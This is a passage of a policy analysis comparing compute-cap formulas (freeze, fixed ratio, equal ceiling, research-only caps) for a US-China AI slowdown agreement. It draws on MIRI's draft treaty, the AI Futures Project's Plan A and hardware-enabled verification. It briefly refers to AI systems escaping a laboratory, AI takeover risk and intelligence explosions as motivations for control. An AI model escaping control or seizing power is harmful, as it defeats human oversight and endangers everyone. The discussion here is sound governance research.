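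Amodei calls a Chinese lead a "grave danger for the United States and the world", fearing that it would end in military domination. The worry is serious, because a country that controlled far more capable AI might face few outside limits, and Chinese citizens can't vote their government out. It is less relevant to loss of control, since an AI system that escaped from an American laboratory would be just as dangerous as one that escaped from a Chinese laboratory. Someone who mainly fears loss of control should therefore offer China better terms than Amodei would.

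Analysts also disagree about how likely China is to overtake the United States. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect pacing to let China win misread China's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, but says Washington must seriously pursue Chinese restraint in return.

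The United States is unlikely to lose its lead in hardware soon unless it sells or gives away a great many chips, though China could overtake it in capability sooner. How the United States compensates China for its consent therefore matters. It could stop a yearly transfer of chips as soon as inspectors found a violation, but it could not recover model files or a stockpile of chips that it had delivered all at once.

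## Which cap formula does each view recommend?

A yearly shipment of chips makes sense only if the two countries already have limits on computing power that can be raised. Those limits would be very different depending on whether the cap formula is a freeze, a fixed ratio, an equal ceiling or headroom.

### One example under every formula

Suppose the leader has nine units of compute and the follower has one, which is about the ratio between the United States and China. Each puts half its compute into research. Research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so the leader's research runs three times as fast. Unless a limit stops it, the follower can double its compute every six months, the growth rate in Gan's model.

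The follower is also six months behind, and it stays there because copying makes up for its slower research. This requires copying to close a ninth of the gap each month.

Let v be a country's research speed as a fraction of the leader's present speed, so the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 1/3. If research continues under a cap, the lead settles where copying exactly offsets the leader's faster research. Measured in months of work at the leader's present speed, that is

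9 × (v of the leader − v of the follower).

If both countries instead stop making their models more capable, and the follower later cheats, the simple version of Gan's catch-up formula says that it draws level after

9 × ln(1 + 2/(3v)) months,

where v is the follower's speed.

| Cap, in units of compute (leader, follower) | Months until the follower reaches its limit | Ratio of research speeds | Lead if research continues (months) | Catch-up time if research stops and the follower cheats (months) |
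|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze (9, 1) | 0 | 3 to 1 | 6 | 9.9 |
| Fixed ratio of 3 to 1 (9, 3) | 9.5 | 1.7 to 1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Headroom for the follower (9, 4) | 12 | 1.5 to 1 | 3 | 6.2 |
| Equal ceiling (9, 9) | 19 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Low equal ceiling (4, 4) | 12 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Cap on research compute only (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 9.9 at first |

The catch-up times apply once the follower has built up to its limit. They are longer under the low equal ceiling than under the high one because a cheater with four units works more slowly than one with nine.

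In Gan's game, an agreement needs a response window of at least 6.9 months if monitoring costs what Gan assumes. The freeze meets that minimum easily, and the three-to-one ratio barely does. If the follower put all its chips into secret research instead of half, the window would be 7.9 months under the freeze but only 5.4 under the ratio, which is too short. Cheaper inspections would help an agreement more than a better formula would, because halving the cost of monitoring would lower the minimum to about 3.4 months, which every cap in the table meets.

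At first, the research-only cap does as well as the freeze, but it gets worse over time because it lets total compute grow. After two years of doubling, the follower would have 16 units, and if it moved half of them into secret research, it would catch up in 3.6 months.

Headroom narrows the lead only if the follower gets more of it relative to its starting stock. If each country's limit were four times its starting stock, at 36 and 4, the ratio would still be nine to one and both countries would do research twice as fast.

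### Keeping the margin

A freeze is the only cap in the table that keeps the whole lead, so it suits Amodei and others who want a margin.

A fixed ratio of nine to one does not limit speed, because if the leader builds more, the follower is allowed to build more too, and both go faster. To slow either of them down, the formula must also cap the leader's computing power.

A different problem with a freeze is that both countries would have a reason to buy as many chips as possible during the talks. If negotiations took a year and both stocks doubled every six months, the freeze would begin at 36 and 4 instead of 9 and 1. Basing the count on a past date would remove that incentive, but any country that had bought chips since then would have to switch them off.

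Parrack suggests a more flexible rule that the United States could adopt without a treaty. The country could use, say, twice as much compute for research as China does and put the rest into safety and security. In the example, the follower uses half a unit for research, so the leader would use one unit and have eight left for everything else. The leader's research would be about 1.4 times as fast as the follower's.

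Under this rule, the American lead in the example would shrink from six months to about 2.6, not grow as Parrack expects, because the leader has slowed down and the follower is still copying. It would stay at six months only if better security cut the rate of copying by more than half, so the rule depends on the security improvements that Parrack also wants.

The rule also requires the United States to know how much compute China uses for research, which is much harder to observe than how many chips it owns. If China doubled its research compute, the United States would have to double its own, so the slowdown would depend on China holding back without any agreement to do so. An agreement that set both budgets would fix this, but China would have to accept half the American budget.

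### Making the stocks equal

People who want parity in compute would choose an equal ceiling, and they have to decide how high it should be.

With a ceiling of nine units, the leader keeps every chip and the follower needs eight more, almost as many as the leader's entire stock. Huawei can't make nearly that many soon, so most of the chips would have to come from American companies. The 19-month estimate in the table therefore depends on the US government allowing those exports. If China's stock doubled once a year instead, catching up would take 38 months. If export controls stayed as strict as they are, the American lead would last for years even though both countries had the same ceiling.

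With a ceiling of four units, the follower needs only three more to reach the cap, but the leader has to idle five of its nine. The leader would be tempted to use the idle chips, because it can switch them back on in an afternoon. Inspectors would have to guard them, or the leader would have to destroy or sell them.

Equal chips don't guarantee equal models either. The lead falls to zero in the table because the follower keeps copying. If the leader secured its laboratories and stopped all copying on the day an equal ceiling of nine took effect, it would still do faster research while the follower bought chips. Its lead would grow from six months to about 13.5 months by the time the two chip stocks matched, and would then stay there.

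The buildup is the most dangerous part of an equal ceiling. If research has stopped, the time the leader would have to answer a breakout shrinks every month, from 9.9 months to 4.6. It falls below Gan's critical value around month ten, halfway through the buildup, so the leader would have a growing reason to leave the agreement before the follower caught up. If research continues, the follower spends the buildup moderately far behind, and the model by Stafford and colleagues predicts that a hostile follower gambles most at that distance. A slower schedule would give the leader more time to learn whether the follower can be trusted, but it would also keep the follower at that distance for longer.

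### Equal limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by researchers at MIRI, sets equal limits on training runs instead of on stocks of chips. It prohibits any run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The 10^24 limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations, and training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, took about five times as many. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

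MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept the loss because they think making superintelligence safe could take decades, while an American pause on its own would gain only around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

The United States would lose its lead in capability, but it would still own about nine times as many chips as China and could use them in monitored data centers to run existing models. In this respect the draft is closer to the research-only cap in the table than to an equal ceiling.

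The draft also bans some research on algorithms, because a limit on operations does little to stop better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by MIRI's Peter Barnett, provides the best evidence for this. Barnett cataloged 36 improvements to pretraining, the long first stage of training, that were used in two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much compute the original researchers used to develop each one. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a model from 2019. A quarter needed almost no computation in total, although testing them required many chips at once.

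The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. That is 1/250 of the level at which MIRI's draft would require permission. An uninspected laboratory with 16 H100s could run the same number of operations in under an hour.

Barnett's numbers may understate or overstate the compute that research would need under a cap. He counted only the experiments in published papers, leaving out failures and most later tests at a larger scale, so real projects used more compute than he recorded. He also left out closed models and the later stages of training. But researchers under a cap would learn to use less compute, and might look for methods that suit small machines. The compute behind new methods is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and if that continues, the typical improvement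 in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s to develop. A cap at that level, 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train leading models in 2025, might slow progress noticeably.

### Better methods and hidden chips

Better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, two years into a freeze, the follower's one unit would do what nine units did at the start. If both countries had the same methods, the leader's nine units would improve as much, and the ratio would stay the same. But both countries would be closer to dangerous capabilities, which the freeze was supposed to prevent.

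A secret method does change the ratio. Suppose one country secretly finds a way to make its computing power three times as effective. If the follower finds it under a freeze, its one unit works like three, and the effective ratio becomes three to one without inspectors noticing. Under an equal ceiling, whichever country finds it does research 1.7 times as fast as its rival. A discovery of this size by the follower would leave the leader ahead under a freeze but put the follower ahead under an equal ceiling, which is a point in favor of a margin. If the leader makes the discovery, the margin grows and the follower has more to fear.

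Hidden chips are a smaller problem, at least at first. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99 percent of the compute that matters sits in large data centers that governments could declare. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's coauthors, cites a median estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. Ignoring other countries' compute, that is 0.05 units in the example.

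If the follower put all 0.05 into secret research while everyone else had stopped, it would need 57 months to close a six-month gap on its own, but only 18 months if it could keep copying what the leader already knew. Hidden chips are therefore much more dangerous when the leader's methods leak.

Headroom for growth under the cap also makes inspection errors more serious. If the world's stock of chips grew a hundredfold and inspectors still missed 0.5 percent of it, the missing chips would equal half of all the chips that existed when the agreement began.

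### Plan A

People who rely on mutual vulnerability may not need a numerical formula, and MAIM doesn't set one. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, makes vulnerability part of a treaty and combines it with parity in capability and a narrowing compute ratio.

The AI Futures Project sets out the plan in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), which reported the scenario's release in July, the means of delay include slower research, more transparency from AI companies and a wider spread of power.

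Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments would set one limit on how capable AI may be and raise it for both countries at the same time and rate. Companies would publish their algorithms but keep their trained model files secure. China would gain from this "enforced tie" because it would otherwise be losing.

Compute would keep growing. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, which also published Parrack's essay, reports that under the plan the United States would go from 80 percent of the world's compute before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, China from 8 to 20 percent, and everyone else from 12 to 45 percent. The American advantage over China would fall from ten to one to less than two to one. Under the square-root rule, American research would go from about three times as fast as China's to 1.3 times as fast.

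To make this safe, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centers there. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own data centers before the other could seize them. The AI Futures Project calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The two countries would then be left with the chips they had stored in the old proportions, 80 to 8. So the plan offers near parity while the agreement lasts and restores the American margin in hardware if the agreement fails.

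The margin would not fully return. Forethought points out that China would keep the published algorithms and probably have the latest chip technology too, and thinks China's industrial strength could then make it dominant. That is a serious objection for anyone who holds the lead view, though Forethought still judges that Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

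Forethought worries most about the size of the buildup. In Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033 and the data centers survived, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day. The square-root rule gives a smaller speedup, but the same year would still shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

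The answer therefore depends on whether the destruction would really happen. Forethought doubts it, with good reason. A country that destroyed its rival's data centers would lose its own, so the fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear launches would also prevent this. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or it could keep them and race. Racing would look attractive, especially because falling back on the stored chips would return China to a tenth of American compute. If China hesitated for even a few days, it might act too late.

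*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the opposite worry, that someone could use the threat of destruction for unrelated purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' chips. The essay also criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for settling disagreements about what to ban, other than presidents threatening each other. One of the plan's writers replied that anyone with a better procedure is welcome to propose it, and that research transparency combined with the threat of destruction would still be better than the present situation.

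*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues for building many chips even under a slowdown, because some progress is useful and hardware is the safest way to get it. Better models can help with safety research, and hardware is safer than algorithms because algorithms leak to covert projects, while guards can watch a data center. Plentiful compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as having models reason in readable text.

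The same essay estimates a 95 percent chance of a great future under a well-run Plan A lasting ten years, 50 percent under a ten-year slowdown that only imposes harsh compute caps, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are the guesses of one person, who coauthored the plan. But the essay has a fair reason for ranking uniform caps lower, since regulators who can count chips but can't tell safety research from capability research would have to restrict both.

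The essay also reports an estimate that any international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. That risk counts against Plan A too, since the compute would still exist after a breakdown. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, thinks building more data centers is wise only if covert projects are a serious concern, verification is reliable and the destruction of compute is reliable. Nobody has yet shown that the last two conditions hold.

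Forethought would start with a hardware freeze instead, banning new chips and factories and letting capability rise slowly through better software. It argues that countries can add compute after a freeze, but if they build first, they would have to destroy valuable data centers to change course. The drawbacks are that software leaks and that models improved this way may reason in forms people can't read.

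A freeze would also preserve the American margin, and Forethought says it wants variants of the plan that do more to keep the current balance. So people who worry about a race after a collapse and people who worry about China both support a freeze, even if they disagree.

Any of these terms could still fail politically. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions that would attract Beijing are the ones most likely to make Washington refuse, and that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American advantage as containment.

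### Equal research, unequal totals

A mixed design might avoid that bind by giving each country parity where parity matters most to it. Capping each country's research compute at half a unit would leave the follower's research as it is and cut the leader's to a third of its present speed. The leader would still have 17 times as much compute for other uses, but the two countries would have equal compute for research.

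IFP recommends something similar as domestic policy. It defines pacing as identifying the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and, past a threshold, moving compute and people into serving customers or into safety work. A country already doing this would find an equal research cap fairly easy to accept, because it could still use its chips profitably to serve customers.

The design would satisfy a follower that fears being left behind by better models, but it would do much less for one that fears being overwhelmed by a larger number of equally good models. Capping total computing power as well as research would help. With total limits of 9 and 3 units, the leader would have 8.5 units for uses other than research and the follower 2.5, a ratio of 3.4 to 1.

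The harder problem is that the leader's spare chips could also do research. If the leader moved all nine units into its laboratories, its research would run 4.2 times as fast as the cap allows, while the follower's one unit would let it reach only 1.4 times. A research cap that set equal limits for both would therefore leave the follower relying on the leader's good faith, or on sabotage, to prevent a sprint it couldn't match.

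Chips that can't do research would solve this. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that the stored stockpiles also include chips that have a particular model built in and can run nothing else. If much of the leader's 8.5 units took that form, the leader could serve customers but not sprint. It would have to replace the hardware to get a better model, so the promise would be expensive and therefore believable.

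Other engineers hope to make ordinary chips enforce the limits. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", imagine AI chips, each with a small extra processor that can prove what the chip has done and restrict what it will do. The possible uses they list include guarantees about the balance of power. In the mixed design, such a processor could let a chip be used freely to answer customers' questions but block it from any training run that exceeded its owner's research limit.

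Both countries would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, if the countries can't agree on a single design, each could make its own processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two gave different results. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished chips. If they took apart one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000, and a 95 percent chance with a batch of 3,000. A secret project large enough to break the cap would need many more chips than that, so sampling should catch it if the tests can recognize a compromised chip.

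Sampling does not cover the chips that companies have already sold without such a processor. Most of these chips are in the United States, and Aarne and Petrie would register and monitor them separately.
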